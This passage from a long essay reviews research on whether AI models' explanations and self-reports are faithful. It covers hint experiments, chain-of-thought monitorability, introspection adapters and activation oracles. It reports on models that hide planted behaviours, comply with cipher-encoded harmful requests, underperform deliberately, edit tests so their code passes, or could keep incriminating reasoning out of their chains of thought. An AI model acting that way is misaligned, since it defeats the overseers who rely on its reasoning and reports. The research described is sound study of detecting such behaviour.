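4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought relies on the hint.

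Five of the hints were pieces of text that attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, the model itself in an earlier conversation, a tag that looked like an answer key, the grading system, or someone who had broken into the answer database. A sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, but this seldom changed the models' answers. The five text hints changed answers in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them.

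In a second method, Young searched each chain of thought for telling phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Model | Hint acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Hint acknowledged, by phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 95 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81 | 72 |
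| Step-3.5-Flash | 75 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 95 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68 | 99 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63 | 75 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61 | 67 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57 | 80 |
| QwQ-32B | 56 | 67 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40 | 37 |

Size explains little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think each have about 32 billion weights, but their rates differ by almost 25 percentage points.

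Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the hint about the break-in 79.4 per cent of the time and the one about the grading system 77.7 per cent, but the professor's opinion only 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent. This is discouraging for the example of the flawed essay, because wanting to please the user is closer to deferring to a professor than to using a stolen answer key.

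The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. Models acknowledged his opinion 97.3 per cent of the time by the second method. A chain of thought can mention that a professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. A mention alone doesn't show that it did, just as a bare mention of the bribe would have been little help to Herbert, the personnel manager.

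Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may come from how Young counted influence. Any added text can change the model's answer when it is nearly undecided, and some of those changes would match the hinted answer by chance. In those cases the model would be right not to cite the hint. Asking each question many times, with and without the hint, would show how often this happens.

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the chain of thought. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. That may be so, but the final answer to a multiple-choice question can also be very short, and a model might leave out the hint for that reason alone.

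Young also cites a result suggesting that models mention a cue mainly when it looks like a problem. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. If other models do the same, then an explanation that omits a harmless-looking factor, such as who wrote an essay, is weak evidence that the factor had no influence.

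### Testing every concept in a question

Hint experiments check only whether an explanation mentions one factor that the researchers added. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Katie Matton and colleagues, tests the factors already in a question, including those that the explanation cites. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as a person's age or a patient's symptoms, and writes new versions in which one concept is changed or removed. The researchers measure how much each change affects the answers and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. They define faithfulness as the correlation between these two measurements, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions.

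In the invented results for the essay, three factors had effects of 2, 5 and 50 points, and the explanations cited them 80, 60 and 0 per cent of the time, respectively. The correlation is about −0.98, so the explanations are misleading as well as incomplete, since they most often cited the factors that mattered least.

Matton and colleagues found that explanations sometimes hid the influence of social identity on a model's answers, and that on medical questions they could mislead readers about which evidence had mattered. As with any test that rewrites the input, replacing one concept may change others. For example, making an essay's examples dull may also make the essay less clear. And since the correlation summarises many answers, a high-scoring model's explanation of a particular answer can still be wrong.

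### Where an unmentioned suggestion acts

When a factor changes a model's answer but the explanation omits it, researchers can try to find where in the reasoning it had its effect. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues studied how two small models judged whether the writers of real accounts of moral conflicts were in the wrong. In half of the trials, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong but were curious what the model thought.

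This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent for a Gemma model and from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent for a DeepSeek model. The researchers searched 500 responses from each model to prompts with the suggestion, and found that at least 4 of the Gemma responses and at least 113 of the DeepSeek responses acknowledged it. These figures are not comparable with Young's, because they include responses that the suggestion may not have influenced. The search may also have missed some acknowledgements.

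A model that answers the same question twice may word its reasoning quite differently, which makes it hard to see what the suggestion changed. Im and colleagues therefore kept the response fixed. They gave the model the same response word by word, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it, and compared the probabilities it gave to each possible next word. They measured the difference as

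KL = Σ over words of *p*(word) · log(*p*(word) ÷ *q*(word))

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities after the two prompts and the logarithm is the natural one. The result is 0 if they are the same. Suppose only two words are possible at some point, "guilty" and "suspicious". Without the suggestion each has a probability of 0.5, and with it the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The difference is 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.22.

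Next, the researchers trained a small network to edit the model's activations so that its predictions after one prompt would match those after the other. For the DeepSeek model, the edits removed 47.8 per cent of the difference. Many of the edits that contributed most were in unexpected places. Some were at the words of the question ("Is the author in the wrong?"), and others were at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks in the response, which have no obvious connection with the content of the reasoning.

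To check whether the original models also used these places, the researchers replaced the activations there with those from the other prompt. This removed 16.2 per cent of the difference for the Gemma model and 19.3 per cent for the DeepSeek model, at least twice as much as the same number of replacements at random places removed. Most of the suggestion's influence must therefore act through other places or depend on more than these replacements could capture. The study covers only one suggestion and one kind of question.

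The edits can change how a model describes the facts. One author had complained about a delayed flight in front of the flight attendants. At a single indentation in the response, an edit that imitated removing the suggestion made the Gemma model more likely to write about the attendants' poor "behavior" instead of their "service", and to write that the author felt "unfairly" treated instead of "dismissed".

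A suggestion can thus work like the position of the stockings, by changing how the case looks to the model. The chain of thought might then list only considerations that support the verdict and that the model really used, but omit the suggestion that led the model to them. A reader would learn some of the model's reasons but not why it found them convincing. The stated reasons may also be ones the model used when it settles on a choice before stating it, as it usually did in the grid experiment, because a consideration written down afterwards may have influenced the choice earlier.

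Tools that read a model's activations do not always add to what we can learn from reading its reasoning. Im and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues (2026) in which such tools gave no additional help in predicting how a model would behave if its input changed.

### Explanations written by a second model

Some developers have one model explain what another system does. This avoids any bias the system might have toward presenting itself well, but the second model may have too little information about the first. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this approach on an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and raises or lowers generation. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the agent's demand estimate, latest observation, forecast and action, and wrote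 one sentence explaining the action.

For each explainer, the researchers picked 20 actions that went the wrong way. For example, the agent had raised generation just before demand fell, although its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. The explanations presented the mistakes as caution about costs, smoothing out demand or following the forecast, and the figures they cited were correct.

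Each model had only 20 cases, so the true rate for GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, and the results do not show that Gemini is worse. Raval and colleagues did not record exactly how they chose the cases, which all came from about eight days of data, and they settled their precise definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. Their prompt also encouraged justification, because they asked why the agent had chosen the action, which presupposes a reason, and told the explainer to concentrate on practical implications instead of the mathematics. They did not try asking whether the action was consistent with the situation.

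Justifying a bad action is also different from misreporting why the agent took it. If the agent lowered generation because it trusted a mistaken forecast, an explanation that cites the forecast is faithful, even though the forecast was a poor reason. The study shows that the explainers seldom pointed out mistakes, but it did not compare their explanations with the calculation the agent used to choose its action. The explainers never saw that calculation. Like the clerk who guessed at the judge's reasons for refusing parole, they would have needed some luck to be correct.

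### Will chains of thought remain informative?

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, which does not require complete faithfulness. If a coding agent writes that it will change the tests so that its program passes, an overseer can stop it without knowing everything that led to the plan. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an overseer can tell something specific about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test for it, one of which uses interventions, as tests of faithfulness do.

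By late 2026, the prospects for monitoring had worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studied two abilities that could make a chain of thought less revealing. One is solving problems without writing out any reasoning. Models get better at this with lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain a base model is about the next word. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. A model that needs to write down less can leave more of what produced its answer out of the text. On these grounds, draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that progress in pretraining makes models harder to monitor.

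The other ability is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which could let a model keep incriminating material out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that they got worse with more training after the base model and with more time to think. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control, so developers cannot count on further training to reduce it. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

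Developers may be able to counteract some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This stage was tested on three models whose chains of thought other training had made less revealing, and monitorability improved in all of them.

An informative chain of thought can still omit the reason. Suppose a model praises half of the essays it receives and criticises the rest. A chain of thought containing only "I will praise this one" removes all uncertainty about which it will do. This would help an overseer who wants to catch undeserved praise, but it would not reveal whether the model praised the essay because it judged the essay good or to please the user.

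## Can models be trained to report the tendencies they have learned?

When asked about itself in general, a model might report that it tends to flatter people, even if it never mentions pleasing the user when it explains a single reply. Researchers can check this kind of report more easily than an explanation of one reply, because they can fine-tune a model to have a tendency and then see whether it describes that tendency correctly.

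In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have particular tendencies. Some learned to prefer a risky chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. When the researchers asked about risk afterwards, these models described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had trained them to describe themselves. Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out that the models could not have copied a sentence such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking" from the training examples, which contained only behaviour.

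In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with openly available models. The risk-seeking model described itself correctly every time, and the model that wrote insecure code did so 85 per cent of the time. Two other models had learned a game in which a player tries to get someone to say a particular word without saying it first. One answered questions about its word correctly 66 per cent of the time, and the other 56 per cent.

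Adding a single fixed vector to the original model's activations worked about as well as fine-tuning. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost at right angles, and each produced accurate answers in the other's setting only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. These models therefore do not seem to have one general way of examining themselves. The risk experiment could also have a simpler explanation, that a general push towards risk makes a model both take the gamble and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers.

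### Planting preferences that nobody could guess

Someone who has to say whether a model likes risk or safety will be right half the time by guessing. Plunkett and colleagues made guessing much harder by planting detailed preferences at random:

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height.
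2. For each attribute they drew a random weight between −100 and 100. (These preference weights are different from the weights of the network.)
3. They scored each option by multiplying every attribute's value by its weight and adding up the results. The character chooses the option with the higher score.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all. The preference weights never appeared in the examples.
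5. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character, every one in a separate conversation, and estimated from these the weights the models were actually using.
6. In further separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for size and 40 for natural light, and two condos differ only in these attributes, which run from 0 to 1. The first condo has 0.9 for size and 0.5 for light, so it scores −72 + 20 = −52. The second has 0.2 for size and 0.3 for light, so it scores −16 + 12 = −4. Macbeth chooses the second condo, which is smaller and darker, because its score is higher.

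The weights are random, so a character is as likely to dislike space as to like it. Guesses based on common sense, such as that he would prefer the large, bright one, are therefore right only half the time. The conversations are also separate, so a model can't look back at its choices and infer its preferences from them.

The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for about 29% and 25% of the variation in those weights. Fine-tuning had instilled the preferences imperfectly, so the models might have kept some of their original preferences, which would have made the weights easier to guess. To check this, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. The original models' answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models were using.

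Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and repeated the experiment with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they found in research on people was about 0.80.

Training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and let the models decide what each would like. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because, without random weights, a model can use the same general knowledge to choose Valjean's cereal and to describe his tastes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) suggest this explanation for other models whose reports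 were better than chance before any fine-tuning.

### An add-on that makes a model describe itself

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model to report its own preferences. A reporter that could be trained once and applied to many models would be more useful. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. The adapter changes a weight matrix *W* to *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of width 16 contains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*.

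Their method is called diff interpretation tuning because it describes the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of the same model, each with its own hidden topic. One version, for example, brought basketball into its answers only when a message began with a certain code. The researchers kept the fine-tuned weights fixed and attached a single adapter to 4,660 of these versions in turn, training it until each version could correctly name its topic when asked. They then attached the adapter to the remaining 100 versions, whose topics had not been used to train it.

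In a second experiment, they fine-tuned each version on 100 news stories based on one headline, and trained another adapter to make the model state the headline. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

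Each adapter worked well on the kind of change it had learned to describe and was almost useless on the other. The topic adapter still worked when an invisible character replaced the code, so it had not just learned to recognise that code.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the code itself, and it failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. These models could report what they tended to do, but not the conditions under which they would do it. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model only has to start behaving in the hidden way to reveal the topic of that behavior, but has to work backwards from its detector to reveal the code.

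### Introspection adapters

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and a wider range of behaviour. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights:

1. Fine-tune hundreds of copies of the model, each to show a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling.
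2. Write descriptions of these behaviours in the first person.
3. Train one adapter so that every copy gives its own description in answer to general questions, for example whether it does anything unusual with certain prompts.
4. Use the adapter on copies left out of the previous step, have another model score the reports, and train the adapter to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones.
5. Attach the adapter to a new model and ask the same kind of question.

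They tested the adapter on AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours that the models had learned to hide. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this suggests, because the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests did almost as well as the adapter. The adapter gave at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models.

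The adapter also worked on models that someone could use to get around a company's safeguards. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, while behaving normally in plain English. They then collected each model's answers and had them summarised as a list of the five most likely behaviours, which included the right one 57.8 per cent of the time. The models reported that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher, so they again left out the condition for the behaviour.

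False reports are the method's most serious weakness. When a model lacks the behaviours used in training, the adapter often makes it claim one of them. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that deliberately underperformed on evaluations and that ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. With the adapter, 33.0 per cent of these models' answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 per cent of answers from models without that tendency. A single answer that mentions it therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

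The training examples also affect the reports. In one comparison, adding models with harmless behaviours to the training set reduced the average rate of correct reports of certain harmful behaviours from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent, apparently because the adapter had learned to favour harmless answers. An adapter trained mainly on models that flatter might well report flattery in a model that is only cheerful.

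Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found in November that adapters of this kind also tend to memorise the models they train on. With 520 training models, the adapter soon reproduced their descriptions almost perfectly and then stopped improving on new ones. Boëlle and colleagues created extra training models by averaging the weights of existing ones:

*θ* = *λθ*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*θ*₂

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the weights of two fine-tuned models, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. The averaged model usually shows both behaviours to some degree, so the adapter learns to give a combined description. On AuditBench, training on these averages raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly 15 to 20 per cent. These figures are for a smaller model answering direct questions, with no investigator to follow up.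 Averaging cannot create behaviours missing from the original set, and changes made by reinforcement learning remain difficult to describe.

Another approach is to question a second model about the fine-tuned one. *LoRAcles* describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about what the adapter has learned. These answers come from the second model, so they cannot show whether the fine-tuned model can report its own tendencies.

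### Questioning activations

Activation decoders also rely on a second model, but they read activations instead of weights. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the design in 2024 as LatentQA. They fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with written questions and answers about them. Activation oracles add more training tasks. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe includes answering yes-or-no questions and predicting the words before or after the point where the activations were taken.

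An oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how researchers insert the model's activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt and follow them with a question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They presented the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the one it read last, and averaged each word's scores across the two orders. They also tried activations from three depths in the network. But an oracle that has to choose between two words will give an answer even if the model has no belief about the matter.

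Oracles are hard to check because activations preserve much of the text the model has processed, so an oracle might reconstruct that text and answer from it. If someone asks whether a model is trying to please the user, the oracle could recover the words "what a wonderful essay" and infer flattery, as any reader would. A fair test should compare the oracle with a model given only the text, or ask about something the text does not reveal, such as a behaviour that researchers planted by fine-tuning.

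An oracle's failure to report something is also not reliable evidence that it is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes between information that is present in an activation and information that an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's answers also do not indicate its level of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* notes that the developers of one oracle acknowledged that it often answers when its confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training oracles on better conversations and giving them activations from several layers at once.

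Decoders can miss a learned tendency because it may not show in the activations on every input. A model that tends to flatter still has that tendency while translating a recipe, but its activations may show no sign of it, so researchers have to choose an input that brings it out. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison on AuditBench, investigators who could use the best tool for examining a model's internals succeeded 44 per cent of the time.

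### Access to the process or a stored description?

A model may correctly report a tendency without the tendency causing the report. When Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned a model to choose small condos for Macbeth, they may have given it both a tendency to choose small condos and a separate stored description of Macbeth as preferring them. The model could then answer questions from the description without drawing on the tendency. In *Self-interpretability* (2025), their summary of the study, they call this cached self-knowledge and say they cannot rule it out.

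Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call the general problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. When researchers change a state inside a model and its report changes to match, the state may have caused the new report, or the intervention may have affected the report by a route that bypasses the state. The same problem arises with people. Someone who has read that most people judge how common things are by how easily examples come to mind may correctly say that she does so too, without having noticed herself doing it.

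The difference matters most in new situations. Training cannot store a description for every situation a model will meet, but a report that depends on the tendency itself should remain accurate wherever the tendency operates. A stored description might also stay the same after further training changes the behaviour.

Earlier evidence does not settle the question. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that others lack. But a model can predict its answer by working it out and then describing it, without knowing why it would give that answer.

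### Injecting a concept

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised an experiment that seems to avoid the bypass. He told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on some trials. On some trials he then added a vector for a concept to the activations, as in steering, and asked whether the model detected anything. One vector came from the difference between text in capitals and text in lower case. The models detected a fair share of the injections and rarely reported one that had not happened.

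Morris and Plunkett first took this as good evidence that the injected state caused the report. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with injection, so it is hard to see how it could make a model say "yes, I detect an injected thought" unless the model somehow registered the change. They gave less weight to the model's ability to name the concept, because steering a model toward a concept makes it more likely to mention that concept anyway.

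A reader objected that an injected concept might lead a model to say "yes", it detects something, because that answer gives it an opening to talk about the concept. The reader compared this to a playwright whom someone bets can't work the word "aardvark" into her play. In a scene where a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain, she has the patient say yes, he feels something, he sees an aardvark. The patient says "yes" only to make room for the aardvark. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could name any concept, and got similar results. This weakens the objection, since "no" now gave the model an equally good opening.

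Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) pointed out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that only the trials with an injection in Lindsey's experiment contained anything unusual. A model that detected only that something was odd would therefore give the same answers as one that detected a change to its activations. To tell the two apart, they added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept.

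Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's version of Claude, so they used open models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced his result when they had to choose between an injection and nothing, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Success in the original test might therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual, at least in these models, though the researchers do not conclude that the models cannot introspect.

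### What would count as proof?

Part of the disagreement is about what introspection requires. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* quotes a lenient definition by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Siyuan Song and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that the model must also be more reliable about itself than an outsider could be with the same amount of computation. A model that reads its own replies and concludes that it flatters people would fail this test, because another model could read the same replies.

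Singh and colleagues set two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning that the answer must not be predictable from the input alone. They re-examined an experiment in which a model learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model, so the model might not have used any information about its own states.

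Their second condition is that the model must represent its own states as states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large would detect many injections, and the activations would cause its reports, but it would not represent anything about itself. Accurate reports alone cannot rule out such a mechanism, so Singh and colleagues ask for tests on which the rival accounts predict different answers and, ultimately, for evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the network.

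Atkinson and colleagues set a weaker standard for introspection and have come closer to showing that models meet it. They count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and "grounded", which means that the process it describes helps to cause it. They repeated Plunkett's experiment with random preferences on open models, whose internals they could inspect, and did not train the models to report. Qwen3-32B learned to act on the preferences before it could describe them well. Partway through training, the correlation between its planted and actual preferences was already 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

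The researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer and found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately. They suspect that the network's existing machinery for putting things into words can use information only if it arrives early enough. In support of this, Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

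Next, they looked for a common cause of choices and reports. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. For every model, they estimated how much each part of a small adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

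This is the best evidence so far that some self-reports draw on the preference that produces the choices rather than on a separate description. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about any single model. An accurate reporter with a low score may be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but have some other source. Also, all the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the others on the earlier one, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference between the groups.

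The results also suggest that the model may use the same stored preference when it chooses and when it reports, rather than monitoring a choice as it happens or reciting a stored description. This would not satisfy Singh and colleagues' second condition, since the model need not represent the preference as its own. But it may be enough for reporting a standing tendency, because the report would depend on the tendency even when the model was not making a choice. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in a strict sense.

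### Does a correct report name a reason?

"I take risks" and "I add errors when asked to correct spelling" describe tendencies. Such descriptions can be accurate without mentioning anything that counts in favour of the behaviour. Quinn's man with the radio, for example, could truthfully report that he turns on every radio he sees.

Shenoy and colleagues' most informative result on this point comes from the model with invented beliefs about which responses reward models score highly. They asked a public copy of it 100 general questions. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. It never reported the aim behind them, which is to get high scores from reward models. The adapter was trained on models with known behaviours, mostly one main behaviour each, so it had little opportunity to learn to report an aim that connects many behaviours.

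The reports in Plunkett's experiment come closer to reasons. A reported weight of −80 for size identifies a consideration and shows that it counts against a condo, and how strongly. Herbert needed this kind of information about the bribe. The weights also allow considerations to compete, since enough natural light can outweigh too much space. But the weights belong to a character whose choices the model imitates, and they describe how an attribute affects the choice without showing that the model takes it to *favour* anything. Graff could compare them to the settings on a bathroom scale. General weights also don't show which consideration decided a particular case when several pointed to the same choice.

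To train an adapter to report aims, researchers would need models labelled with their reasons for acting. They could fine-tune some models to please, some to encourage and some to judge essays honestly, but they could not tell from the training alone which reasons the models had learned. A model trained on replies that please people might have acquired the aim of pleasing or only a set of flattering habits. If the researchers labelled it "aims to please" in either case, the adapter would learn to repeat their interpretation. They would first need to establish each model's reason in some other way, for instance by making it certain that the user will be pleased and checking whether the model praises the essay less.

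## Do the reasons a model gives govern what it does next?

A person can give a false reason for one decision and then start acting on that reason in later ones. Suppose a manager turns down an applicant out of vague dislike but says it is because he lacks experience. Her colleagues will expect her to turn down other inexperienced applicants, and they may criticise her if she hires one. If she meets that expectation, experience will start to affect her decisions, and people who believed her will predict them correctly.

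Uwe Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that explanations of AI decisions have no such effect. He is replying to Zerilli and others who say that human decisions are as opaque as those of machines. They rely on experiments such as one in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly handed them the other picture. Most didn't notice the switch, and they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

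Peters points out that when participants chose between the same faces again, they kept picking the one they had defended. In a similar experiment, researchers misled people about which side of a policy question they had taken. The resulting change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who give a reason for a decision commit themselves to thinking and acting in line with it.
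2. They often keep this commitment, so the reason becomes one of the causes of their later decisions.
3. An explanation of an AI system's decision has no effect on the system's later decisions.
4. A false explanation of a human decision can therefore become accurate, while a false explanation of an AI system's decision stays false until someone corrects it.
5. Human decisions are therefore sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems.

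For example, a system that predicts reoffending might rely on ethnicity while its explanation cites age, because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will continue to be wrong, whereas a judge who cited age could make sure that she based her future decisions on it.

The experiments support the second premise less well than they seem to. They show people sticking to a choice they had defended, but if stated reasons guide later choices, someone who said she liked a face for its smile would also have to prefer other smiling faces. Peters adds that people rarely accuse one another of inconsistency, though this may be because few people check. Still, he concludes only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent.

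### When one network both decides and explains

The first two premises are about people. The third depends on the kind of system Peters has in mind, in which one program makes the decision and a separate tool, such as LIME, explains it. The tool cannot change the program. Peters also argues, again assuming two separate systems, that engineers would not want it to, because a simple explanation that controlled the output would make the complex program pointless.

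A language model uses the same weights to decide and to explain, so the third premise no longer follows from the design. Within a conversation, the model's explanation becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. In the grid experiment, adding one sentence about the best move often changed the move. But a new conversation normally starts without the earlier text. A model that tells one user it rejected an applicant for lack of experience may recommend an equally inexperienced applicant to another user an hour later, with no colleagues to object. Further training could correct such inconsistencies, as colleagues would, by rewarding the model when its words and actions agree.

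### Explanations that follow behaviour

Words and conduct would also agree if a model's explanations changed whenever its behaviour did. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found an effect of this kind in Qwen3-8B. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and again without it.
2. Use the two answers to write a correct reply to the question "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?"
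3. Fine-tune the model on these replies, while penalising changes in how it answers the original questions.
4. Record its answers again. They will have shifted somewhat despite the penalty, so some of the correct explanations will be different.
5. Ask the model to explain itself, and check whether its explanations fit its old behaviour or its new behaviour.

Suppose the model first answered A with the hint and B without it, but answers B both times after training. The explanation it learned to give, that removing the hint would change its answer to B, is no longer true. When the old and new explanations differed in this way, the model favoured the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for verdicts on moral conflicts and 63 per cent for refusals that might depend on the user's role.

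Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. In another version, the researchers kept rewriting the training explanations, and the effect appeared only when at least about 70 per cent of them fitted the model's current behaviour. Yet it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model whose correct explanations matched Qwen's only 53 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain when the effect occurs.

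The most useful result is that the model could usually explain answers it had not been trained to explain. The researchers trained it to answer nonsense questions, but to explain only its answers to ordinary ones. It explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5 per cent of the time. On new nonsense questions its explanations were correct 79.8 per cent of the time, whereas a model without the nonsense training performed at chance level.

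Some evidence also comes from inside the network. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt to another, the changes that most affected the answer also tended to most affect the explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

This is good evidence that explanations can keep up with changes in behaviour. But whereas the manager in Peters's example changes her conduct to fit the reason she gave, Qwen's explanations change to fit its conduct. If such a model became more flattering, it might report the change and carry on flattering. Each model also learned to explain only whether a hint changes its answer, which doesn't show whether it took the hint as a reason.

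### Training words and conduct to agree
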